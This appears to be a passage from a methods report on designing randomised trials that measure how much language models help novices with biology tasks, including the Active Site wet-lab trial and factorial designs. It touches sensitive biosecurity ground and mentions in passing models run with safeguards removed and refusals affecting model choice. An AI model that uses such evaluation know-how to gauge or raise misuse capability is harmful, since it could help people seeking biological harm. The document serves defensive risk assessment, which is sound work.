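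A person can also be a novice in one field and skilled in another. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, modified a biological AI model over a weekend with the help of a coding agent. They acknowledge that they would need a control group to measure the agent's contribution precisely. A study that recruits "novices" should therefore record their experience in computing as well as in biology.

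Giving testers the tools matters most when the attacker is a life scientist who has never used them. Lee and colleagues base their tests on such a person, who knows some biology but would need help to choose a tool, set it up and run it. They found that giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve the results, so researchers can't assume that a tester who knows more biology will get more out of an agent.

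An expert team would already have biological design tools and people who can run them. Leaving the tools out would handicap both the group with the model and the group without it, but including them does not guarantee a large uplift, because the team doesn't need a model to operate its software. A model might let the team try many more designs in the same time. A study of experts should therefore measure the number and quality of designs within a time limit, since a yes-or-no outcome could miss that gain. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns teams with more resources than a lone novice, so a trial without design tools would be weak evidence about whether a model meets it.

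The other objections depend more on how researchers design the study than on the attacker. Much of the hazard comes from the task, and choosing a harmless target removes most of it, though participants still gain skills they could misuse. Attribution becomes harder mainly when only one arm has the tools. Computing for small tools is cheap. At *ReproBAIT*'s average of $21 per attempt, one attempt by each of 200 testers would cost about $4,200. Larger tools would cost more, and staff who can install software, answer questions and grade designs may cost more still.

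### Designs between full access and none

Researchers can give testers a harmless proxy task. RAND's glowing protein is a good example because anyone can see whether the final design works. Besides the usual doubt about proxy tasks, the drawback is that an agent may have memorized published designs for such a familiar protein. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing a less familiar harmless protein and checking whether the tester's design copies a known one.

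Alternatively, a specialist can run the software on request. Testers choose the tool and what to run, then interpret the output themselves. This avoids training every tester and keeps hazardous software off their computers. However, testers no longer need the model's help to install and operate the software, so the study doesn't measure that help. This suits a study of an attacker who has a technical colleague, but it would underestimate uplift for an attacker working alone.

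The specialist must follow the same rules for both arms. If the specialist corrects mistakes in a request, the control group may receive help that the model would otherwise have provided, and the measured uplift will shrink. Researchers can have testers submit written requests and hide which arm each came from, although requests drafted by a language model may be easy to recognise.

Giving the tools to both arms is the most direct way to estimate what the tested model adds to them. Researchers must then decide whether to install the software. Installing it and providing examples better represents a laboratory with technical support, but it removes a barrier that the model might have helped testers overcome. If researchers provide only the files and enough computing power, the study better represents a person working alone, and the model's help with installation counts towards uplift.

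Testers could make the comparison fairer by giving both groups a fixed pipeline that takes a target and returns designs, so that nobody has to operate each tool. The control group would have only the pipeline, and the other group would also have the tested model. Any difference between them would then come mostly from the model's advice, its choice of tools or its changes to the procedure, rather than from the convenience of having the software run for them. A third group with the separate tools but no pipeline would show how much that convenience helps. If the pipeline alone produces most of the gain, withholding the tested model would do little to stop people who can get the pipeline.

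## What is measured when testers may use several models

Giving testers several language models raises much the same problem as giving them design tools, because any of the models could be the reason a tester succeeds. Suppose one arm of a trial can use models A, B and C, and the other arm can use none of them. The researchers have then assigned access to the three models as a package, which statisticians call a compound treatment. Each tester decides which model to open, when to switch, and whether to check one model's answer against another's.

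### The effect of a menu

A trial in which testers may use several models estimates the effect of access to the whole set, which can be smaller or larger than the effect of the best model alone. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people complete a task with only the internet, 30% with the internet and model A, and 20% with the internet and model B. If people given both models pick one at random and use only that one, 25% succeed. If the models help different people, and everyone finds the one that helps them, 40% succeed. Conflicting advice could also push the rate below 20%. Researchers therefore can't work out the effect of either model alone from the result for both.

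When some people ignore the offer, researchers can still estimate the effect of using the menu. Suppose offering the menu raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, but a fifth of the people offered it never open any model. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the whole gain comes from the other four-fifths, whose success rate rises by 15 points (12 ÷ 0.8). This calculation is valid because researchers assigned the offer at random.

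It does not work for individual models. If each tester uses only one model, then

effect of the offer = (share using A × A's effect on its users) + (share using B × B's effect on its users) + …

The trial measures the left side of the equation, and the shares come from usage records. That single equation still has an unknown effect for each model, plus another for each combination of models that testers use.

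Comparing A's users with B's users does not solve the problem, because testers choose their models and tend to switch when they are stuck. Imagine 100 testers who have two identical models under different names and all start with A. Fifty make smooth progress and stay with A, and 40 of them finish. The other 50 get stuck and switch to B, and 10 of them finish. The success rate is 80% for those who stayed with A and 20% for those who switched to B, although the models are the same. The bias can also favor the second model, which will look better than it is if only the most persistent testers try it. Researchers can adjust for differences they recorded before the trial, such as experience in biology, but those records cannot fully account for who gets stuck during the trial.

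### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial that tested access to several models. Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. They attended 39 four-hour sessions.

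Both arms had the same internet resources, and neither could ask anyone for advice online or study the tasks at home. For the 76 people in the Internet arm, the researchers blocked AI answers in search results as well as chatbots. The 77 people in the LLM arm could switch between the following models or use them side by side:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series
- Google's Gemini 2.5 series
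- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series.

The researchers chose these three companies because their models scored highest on relevant biology benchmarks. They blocked every other company's models to limit variation in the quality of help. They name Grok, GitHub Copilot and Reddit Answers as examples of what was blocked, but the rule also excluded open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek.

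The available models changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. The researchers had defined the treatment as access to all of the three companies' frontier models, so it included new releases. They report one result for the whole eight weeks and no separate results for individual models.

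Paskov and colleagues call this issue intervention fidelity, meaning whether the treatment people received matches the one the study specified, and class it among the problems most specific to LLMs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning model versions during a trial. Active Site's approach is defensible if the aim is to learn what people can do with whatever these companies currently offer, since real users work that way, but it makes the result harder to tie to a particular list of models. Half of the LLM arm had completed the cell culture task after about 31 days, before GPT-5 was available, so GPT-5 cannot have helped them. The RNA task opened only at session 23, and participants had GPT-5 for most of the time they could work on it.

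### Results for the two arms

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Outcome | LLM arm | Internet arm | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
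|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Nine people completed the core sequence, four with LLMs and five without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain from LLMs, but its result is evidence against a very large one. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 6.9 points, well below the 21.6-point gap the researchers had assumed when planning the trial (40.4% success with LLMs and 18.8% without).

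The result also surprised forecasters. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was 27% with LLMs and 12% without. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% with LLMs and 30% without.

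Intermediate outcomes favoured the LLM arm more clearly. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The researchers also set a milestone for partial success on each task. More of the LLM arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). The rate was 13% in both arms for virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

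The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The LLM arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLM access helped people get further.

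After seeing that completions were rare, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with cautious starting assumptions. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, but the ratio in the raw data was 0.79. These differ in direction because the raw ratio is based on nine successes, while the model also uses data on how people did on each task. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance, and its interval includes no effect and some harm. Until there is another trial, it is best treated as a reason to expect a modest benefit.

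### Offer and use in the trial

Active Site mainly estimated the effect of offering participants AI access. The researchers analysed everyone in their assigned arm, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Four people in the Internet arm admitted using AI tools at least once, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The researchers also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In this group, 80% of the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the Internet arm, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). However, attendance was not random. If people who found the models unhelpful were more likely to stop coming, the LLM arm's regular attenders would be an unusually successful group. It is reassuring that 64 people remained in each arm, but people could still have left the two arms for different reasons.

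Almost everyone in the LLM arm used the models at least once. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without opening one, so the effect of being offered the models should be nearly the same as the effect of using them at all. The amount of use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. That inference is weak because people chose how much to use the models. If those who were struggling asked more questions, heavy use could be associated with poor results even if it helped. The estimate was also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use and a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

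The split between companies has the same weakness. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. These shares measure how much text each company's models handled, and a long, fruitless exchange uses more tokens than a short correct answer. Refusals may also have influenced the shares. According to the trial's paper, the models had no safety classifiers, but Parry and colleagues write that only some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. If one model refused more often than another, participants would have had a reason to switch that was largely unrelated to either model's knowledge. The chat logs, which researchers reanalysed in 2026, contain more detail than token counts, but participants' choice of model was still not random.

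### Evidence about the group and about each model

The trial supports the conclusion that access to the leading mid-2025 models as a group, on top of the internet, did not greatly increase the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks. A result about the models as a group is useful for judging the overall danger from AI, and forecasters used it that way. Of the 65 people in Parry and colleagues' survey who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and 30 left it unchanged.

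A group result can't show whether one company's models produced most of the gain in cell culture or every company's models contributed equally. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* has the same limitation, because its treatment group could also use several models.

Even if three companies' models together produced no large gain, one of them might have done so alone, because people who can choose among models may do worse than they would with a single model. In the cloning task, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants in the LLM arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the Internet arm, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. A novice usually can't tell which advice is bad, and one who followed bad advice from one model might have done better with access only to another.

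The trial also didn't test open-weight models, since neither arm could use them. Its result is an uncertain forecast for open-weight models that later matched the mid-2025 models on benchmarks, because models with equal scores may not help equally. The trial can't show what the three companies' models would add for someone who already has an open-weight model, because its control group had no AI.

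### Isolating one model while keeping other tools

To attribute an effect to one model, researchers have to randomise at least part of what each tester can use. They can randomise which model is available, randomly assign a model for each task, or randomly replace one option in an otherwise fixed set of models and tools.

The simplest design gives every tester the same outside tools and randomly assigns each one model A, B or C. Researchers can then compare A with B when people also have search and software. Splitting testers this way makes differences harder to detect. Active Site's LLM arm would have split into three groups of about 26, and at a success rate of 5%, one or two people in each would have completed the core sequence. Even for cell culture, where most people succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would have been about 25 percentage points.

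Testers with only one model also can't check its answers against another's. Researchers can restore some of this ability by giving each tester two of the three models. If one group has A and C and another has B and C, the difference between their results is the effect of having A instead of B alongside C. Researchers could add a group with all three models to measure what each one adds to the other two.

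Assigning a model for each task needs fewer people, because researchers can compare each person's results across models, and differences in skill between people matter much less. Each tester uses A for some tasks and B for others, in a random order. But testers keep what they learned from A when they move to B. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the model they used for the first task would also have affected the second. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, so a fair comparison would require using each model equally often on each task. This design suits sets of short, unrelated tasks better than an eight-week project. It is also somewhat artificial, because real users don't have to change models when they start a new task.

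The most realistic option is to give each arm a fixed set of models and vary only one of them. One arm has models A, B and C, the other has D, B and C, and all testers can switch between their models and cross-check answers as they please. If D is a new version of A, the difference between the arms is the effect of the upgrade on people who keep their other models. To learn what an entirely new model adds, researchers would give one arm B and C and the other arm B, C and D.

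Letting testers use other models dilutes the measured effect. Suppose the arms differ in one model, a third of testers rely on it, and the change raises those testers' success rate by 15 percentage points. The difference between whole arms is then only 5 points, which takes many more people to detect. The estimate also applies only to that set of models, so researchers need to report the version of each one.

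When a model is released during a trial, researchers can run the same comparison. When GPT-5 came out, Active Site could have given it to a random half of the LLM arm and left the other half with the original set of models. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts of this kind among possible solutions for the field. With fewer than 40 people in each half and 12 sessions left, the comparison would have detected only a very large effect. It would also have measured the effect of getting GPT-5 late in a project, when many participants had already finished cell culture.

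Researchers may prefer a shared menu because it costs less. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. He or she argues that testing several models together is more efficient than running a trial for every release, and that adding a model is straightforward once people have been recruited. This is true of a shared menu, where an added model needs no extra participants. A separate arm of 75 people would cost about $930,000 at the trial's average, though probably less in practice because most of the costs are fixed.

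METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, it suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. A continuous trial could give results for individual models if each new group of participants were randomly split between the old set of models and the updated one.

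## Tester skill, training and time

Two people using the same models can get very different results, since one may be better at phrasing requests and knowing when to doubt a reply. Testers also differ in their skill with other tools, such as scientific databases or the command line, and some studies give testers more time than other studies do. Readers can mistake the effect of AI skill, other skills or extra time for a capability of the tested model.

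Skill or time is a confounder when it differs between the arms, because that difference could also explain the result. Random assignment removes such differences on average, but the arms of a small trial can still be uneven. Suppose researchers randomly split 20 testers, ten of them skilled AI users, into two arms of ten, and both arms may use open-weight models. There is an 18% chance that one arm gets seven or more of the skilled users. If skilled users complete the task 60% of the time and the others 20%, a split of seven and three gives expected success rates of 48% and 32%, a difference of 16 percentage points even if the tested model adds nothing.

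When both arms have the same mix of skill levels, skill does not confound the comparison, but it can limit how far the result generalises. Suppose a model raises success by 25 points among skilled users and by 5 points among everyone else. A trial in which a fifth of the testers are skilled would find an uplift of 9 points, which understates the uplift for skilled attackers and overstates it for people who have never used a chatbot.

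Testers' other skills and the time they are given can limit how far a result applies in the same way. A trial with programmers in both arms is fair, but it can't measure how much the model helps people who could not have installed the software themselves. A one-day limit is also fair to both arms, but practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that what novices learn from AI in days may be very different from what they learn in weeks or months.

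### Novices with up to 13 hours

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on skill and time. The researchers recruited 57 biology novices in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between LLMs and internet-only access from one task to the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to a condition and gave them long tasks from two further benchmarks, usually one task each.

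Participants in the LLM condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Participants in the internet condition searched the web with AI answers turned off. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

Participants did better with LLMs on seven of the eight benchmarks. Overall, their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with LLMs as without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gap was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where the mean score was 0.778 with LLMs and 0.167 without. On another coding task from the same benchmark, nobody in either condition scored any points.

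These participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. The uplift may therefore be larger than it would be for people who know little about either biology or AI. The alternating design keeps differences in ability between people from affecting the comparison, but it could also shrink the measured uplift, because someone who learned laboratory terms from a model in one task could use them in the next task without the model.

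### Comparing novices with experts

Zhang and colleagues had scores from biology experts on four benchmarks, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three. The novices scored 41.3% to the experts' 31.0% on the human pathogens test, and 27.7% to 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

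The experts could not use LLMs and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so time is a confounder. An extra hour might help an expert considerably, even though the scores of novices with only the internet barely changed as they worked. The novices' lead on the VCT could also be due to chance. About two novices answered each of 60 VCT questions. Even if all 120 answers had come from people with LLMs, the margin of error on their score would be about 8 points, which is larger than their lead of 5.5.

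The VCT has also become a popular illustration of the gap between people and models. A May 2026 Hindustan Times article, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, gives scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with LLMs, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. These scores come from different sets of questions. The novices answered 60 of the test's 322 questions, and about three dozen experts took portions of the test. The article doesn't say which models or questions produced the 55% to 61% range. In April 2026, SecureBio, which developed the test, measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions, its highest result up to then. SecureBio also reports scores on a text-only subset, so the article's higher range may come from that subset or from other models.

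The comparison also mixes generations of models, because the novices used models from 2025. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3%. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 49.2% alone, and GPT-5.5 later scored 56.2% alone. If the questions were of similar difficulty, the use of a newer model accounts for only 7 of the 31 points between the novices and GPT-5.5. The other 24 points are the gap between the novices and the best model in the same study.

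### Why novices scored below the models

| Test | Questions given to novices | Novices with LLMs | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 40 | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 28 | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) |
| Human pathogens | 40 | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test | 18 | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

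On most benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had LLMs. Copying that model's answer to every molecular biology question would have nearly doubled the novices' score. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (2025) cites a randomised trial with a similar result, in which LLMs alone did better at diagnostic reasoning than people with or without LLMs.

Humanity's Last Exam is a weak exception. A score of 27.8% on 18 questions means five correct answers, about one more than the best model's score would give. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

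The gap may be partly because participants didn't know which answer to trust. About half of those with LLMs expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and 83% tried to verify the models' answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some participants overruled correct answers. But this is only a correlation, and people may defer more when a question is easy and the model's explanation is clear.

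Prompting probably mattered too. In the tests of models alone, the researchers asked for every correct statement in a list. One participant complained that a model had looked only for the best-fitting answers, which a clearer prompt might have fixed. Motivation may have mattered as well. Most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to keep trying. Refusals probably explain less, because the comments of about 90% of participants with LLMs showed no sign of trouble getting past safeguards.

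The gap means that uplift among these novices is a poor guide to the most a model could add. They might have gained much more from the same models if they had known how to use them. The score of a model working alone is not a firm upper limit either, because a skilled person can catch the model's errors. Tasks that require laboratory work also still need a person.

### What changed during the task

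In the study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio, participants submitted their best answer so far every 30 minutes and rated their confidence in it. On most benchmarks, the scores of people with LLMs rose over time, while those of people with only the internet stayed almost flat. Stopping everyone after half an hour would therefore have shown less uplift on those benchmarks.

More time did not always help. On the long virology task, people with LLMs scored slightly lower as they worked. The researchers had given everyone a key scientific paper for this task, so the LLMs may have had less to add.

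Participants could also stop early if they felt they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. This makes the later scores harder to interpret if they come only from people who were still working, and it meant that overconfident people could stop too soon. Participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with LLMs and about 35% of the time without them.

### Whether to train testers

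Testers can make a capable model look less useful by using AI too little or too much, and practitioners have seen both. Many practitioners who spoke to McCaslin and colleagues said that people with AI tools use them less than researchers expect. Some don't realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. Other practitioners had seen people rely so heavily on AI that they forgot they could still search the web.

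Paskov and colleagues list testers' uneven and changing AI skill among the problems that standard remedies from other kinds of trial do not adequately solve. Training testers is the obvious response, but whether it improves a study depends on what the study is meant to find out.

The argument for training testers is that a safety test should establish what the model could enable. A determined attacker can practise for months, so a finding of little uplift among untrained people may soon be out of date. Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought participants in tests of maximum capability should be trained or already know the tools.

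The argument against training testers is that trained users may be rare outside the study. An official who wants to know how many people could misuse a model this year needs testers with ordinary habits. Researchers who understand the task may also teach testers a good strategy along with the software, and the study would then measure the effect of that teaching as well as the effect of the model.

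The argument for training testers is stronger when a study informs a release decision, because the people of most concern have time to learn and a falsely reassuring result could do serious harm. Untrained testers are better for estimating present misuse. Neither choice shows who gains most from AI. Joe Torres, an author of the Active Site trial, told the Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI makes the biggest difference for experts with laboratory experience or for "AI power users".

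Researchers can also measure the effect of training. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which Franco and colleagues had 572 students learn some Esperanto. One group could only browse the web, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn. On a later exam without AI, the ChatGPT group without guidance scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than the browsing group and the one with guidance scored 0.12 lower, but neither difference was detectable statistically. The exam measured what students had learned, not whether guidance helps people *while* they use a model. An uplift study could use the same three groups and test people with the model still available.

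### Ten hours and four tools

A study has to account for the time testers spend in training. Suppose both groups have ten hours, including any training. The control group has only a search engine, so it starts immediately and finishes one step of the task per hour. The treatment group has four unfamiliar tools: the tested model, an open-weight model, a protein design program and a coding environment. Its members spend two hours learning them and then finish 1.2 steps per hour. After ten hours, the control group has finished 10 steps and the treatment group 9.6 (8 hours × 1.2). The study therefore shows a small loss, even though the tools made people 20% faster once they had learned them.

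In general, if each person has T hours in total and spends L of them learning the tools, the treatment arm comes out ahead only if

working speed with the tools ÷ working speed without them > T ÷ (T − L).

With two hours of learning out of ten, people must work more than 1.25 times as fast to come out ahead. A longer study lowers that bar:

| Total hours per person | Steps by control group | Steps by treatment arm | Difference |
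|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 21.6 | +1.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 45.6 | +5.6 |

Two hours of learning could change the conclusion of a one-day study, but would hardly have mattered over the 39 four-hour sessions in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The table compares the arms after equal total time, including training, which is the right comparison for a beginner deciding whether to learn the tools for a single short task. If both arms instead get ten hours of working time after training, the treatment arm finishes 12 steps and the control arm finishes 10. That comparison better represents someone who already knows the tools, or an attacker with months to spare, for whom two hours of learning is trivial.

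Both comparisons measure the combined effect of all four tools. If the control group also had the other three, and each tool took half an hour to learn, the control group would have 8.5 working hours left and the treatment group 8. The tested model would then have to make people only about 6% faster to make up for the extra half hour of learning.

### Designs that account for skill and time

Training both groups is the simplest way to make the comparison fairer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the treatment group is trained, its members may also learn some chemistry or biology, which would inflate the uplift. The control group can spend the same number of hours learning to search the web and use scientific databases. If both groups have other language models, everyone can take the same lesson in prompting, and the treatment group then needs only a short introduction to how the tested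 model differs. The lessons should use examples from an unrelated subject.

Practice tasks show whether the training worked. Researchers can ask everyone to complete a small exercise with each tool before the main task, so that a forgotten password or a failed installation doesn't use up working time. They should be careful about excluding people who fail, because the remaining testers no longer represent novices in general. If more people drop out of one arm than the other, the arms are also no longer comparable.

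Researchers should measure testers' skill before assigning them to arms. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using such measurements to select participants, balance the arms or adjust the results afterwards. A short test is more informative than a questionnaire, since people may misjudge their own ability. To measure AI skill, researchers could have testers solve a problem outside biology with an older model. A separate exercise could measure skill with databases or the command line. Adjusting for AI skill measured at the end of the trial may remove part of the effect researchers want to estimate, because testers can gain that skill by using the tested model.

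Randomising within skill groups prevents a lopsided split. In the example with 20 testers, researchers would randomly assign five of the ten skilled users to each arm, and do the same with the other ten. They could also report uplift separately for skilled and unskilled users, although reliable estimates for each group would require many more testers. Readers could then weight the two estimates to match the population they care about. If skilled users gain 25 points and unskilled users gain 5, the average uplift is 9 points when a fifth of people are skilled and 21 points when four-fifths are.

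If researchers record results at several times, log learning and working hours separately, and let both arms continue long enough, they can use one trial to compare the arms after equal total time and after equal working time. When someone finishes early, researchers can carry that person's last answer forward so that later averages still include everyone. If scores in the treatment arm are still rising at the end, people with more time might gain more than those in the trial did.

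Running the models alone on the same questions that testers receive adds little to a study's cost, because it needs no extra participants. The models should be the same versions that testers use, with the same access to the web and other tools. SecureBio already runs models under identical configurations for its public dashboard, which makes their scores comparable with one another. An uplift study could make testers' scores comparable with the models' by using the same questions and scoring rules for both. If trained testers came much closer to the models' scores than untrained testers did, lack of skill would be a likely reason for the gap between untrained testers and the models.

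## Separating the tested model's effect from that of its tools

The score of a model working alone shows what testers might gain from it, but not how much of their success comes from the model and how much from the search engines, programs and other models they use with it. To find out, researchers have to see how testers do without the model, without the other tools, and without either. A factorial design does this by varying two or more tools independently and testing their combinations.

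### A two-by-two design

The simplest factorial design treats the whole outside toolkit as one component. Researchers randomly assign each tester to get the tested model or not and, independently, to get the toolkit or not. This creates four groups, called cells: neither, the toolkit only, the model only, and both. In the formulas below, P is the success rate in a cell.

A simple effect is what one component adds while the other stays fixed. The model has two of them:

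model's simple effect without the toolkit = P(model only) − P(neither)

model's simple effect with the toolkit = P(both) − P(toolkit only).

The model's main effect is the average of these two numbers. The interaction is the second minus the first:

interaction = P(both) − P(toolkit only) − P(model only) + P(neither).

A positive interaction means that the model adds more for people who have the toolkit than for people who don't, and a negative one means that it adds less. The formula treats the two components alike, so it also gives the change in the toolkit's effect when people have the model. (Some statistics textbooks halve this number, so readers need to check which version a study uses.)

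An ablation effect is the loss from removing one component from the full set. The loss from removing the model is P(both) − P(toolkit only), which equals the model's simple effect with the toolkit. The loss from removing the toolkit is P(both) − P(model only).

The main published uplift studies cover only two of the four cells. RAND and OpenAI compared people who had the internet with people who had both the internet and a model. If the internet counts as the toolkit, those groups are "toolkit only" and "both". Comparing them is enough to estimate the model's effect for people who have the internet, but not to learn whether the model would have helped more or less without the internet.

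### Two cases with the same average

Two invented cases show what the other cells can reveal.

| | Neither | Toolkit only | Model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Case B | 10% | 50% | 55% | 60% |

Case A could arise if the toolkit includes a protein design program that most novices can't operate. The program helps a few people by itself, and the tested model helps some by explaining the biology. The model can also run the program, so the two together help far more people. Case B could arise if the toolkit includes an open-weight model almost as good as the tested one. Most testers get as far with either model as they would with both, and the 40% who fail with both may be stuck on something neither can fix, such as laboratory technique.

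| Quantity, in percentage points | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's simple effect without the toolkit | 20 | 45 |
| Model's simple effect with the toolkit (its ablation effect) | 35 | 10 |
| Model's main effect | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Toolkit's simple effect without the model | 15 | 40 |
| Toolkit's simple effect with the model (its ablation effect) | 30 | 5 |
| Interaction | +15 | −35 |
| Gain from both together | 50 | 50 |

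A study that only removes components from the full set can mislead readers about the components' combined effect. In Case B, removing the model lowers performance by 10 points and removing the toolkit lowers it by 5, so a reader might conclude that neither matters much, although together they add 50. In Case A, the two removal effects are 35 and 30 points, which add up to 65, although the combined effect is only 50. The sum is too high because 15 of those 50 points appear only when people have both components, and so are included in both removal effects.

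Comparing people who have only the model with people who have only the toolkit doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the difference is 5 points in both. It is unclear whether the treatment group in Amazon's study could search the web, so the study may have made this comparison.

Whether an interaction is positive or negative can depend on the measure. In Case A, the model raises the success rate from 10% to 30% for people without the toolkit and from 25% to 60% for people with it. The toolkit appears to weaken the model's effect when measured as a ratio (3 without the toolkit, 2.4 with it) but to strengthen it when measured as a difference (20 percentage points without, 35 with). Differences are more useful for a safety decision because they translate directly into extra successes. In Case B, both measures show that the model adds less for people who have the toolkit.

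### Equal credit and opposite decisions

Researchers who want a single number for each component can use the Shapley value, which gave each firm 16 points in the example of two rival releases. It is the average of what a component adds over every order in which researchers could add the components. With two components there are only two orders. If the model comes first, it adds its simple effect without the toolkit. If the toolkit comes first, the model adds its simple effect with the toolkit. The model's Shapley value is therefore

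Case A: (20 + 35) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points

Case B: (45 + 10) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points.

The toolkit's value is 22.5 points in each case, and the two values add up to the total gain of 50. Simple effects and ablation effects don't generally add up to the total, so the Shapley value appeals to anyone who wants to divide the whole gain without double counting.

It does this by splitting the interaction equally between the model and the tools. In Case A, the model gets the 20 points it adds alone plus half of the 15 extra points, for a total of 27.5. In Case B, it gets 45 points minus half of 35, which is also 27.5, so the result doesn't show whether the interaction was positive or negative.

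The difference matters to an official deciding whether to withhold the model. If the toolkit is already public, withholding the model would reduce success from 60% to 25% in Case A, but only to 50% in Case B. An official who saw only the figure of 27.5 points would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

| Decision | Relevant quantity | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model when the toolkit is public | Model's simple effect with the toolkit | 35 points | 10 points |
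| Whether to restrict the toolkit when the model is public | Toolkit's simple effect with the model | 30 points | 5 points |
| Whether to restrict both | Gain from both together | 50 points | 50 points |
| How much to spend on other defences if both are public | Success rate with both | 60% | 60% |
| How to divide responsibility or costs between their suppliers | Shapley values of model and toolkit | 27.5 and 22.5 points | 27.5 and 22.5 points |

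In Case A, withholding the model prevents 35 of the 50 points, and restricting the toolkit as well prevents another 15. In Case B, restricting either one has little effect, and only restricting both would bring success back to 10%. If the toolkit contains open-weight models, it can no longer be restricted, and withholding the tested model can prevent only 10 points.

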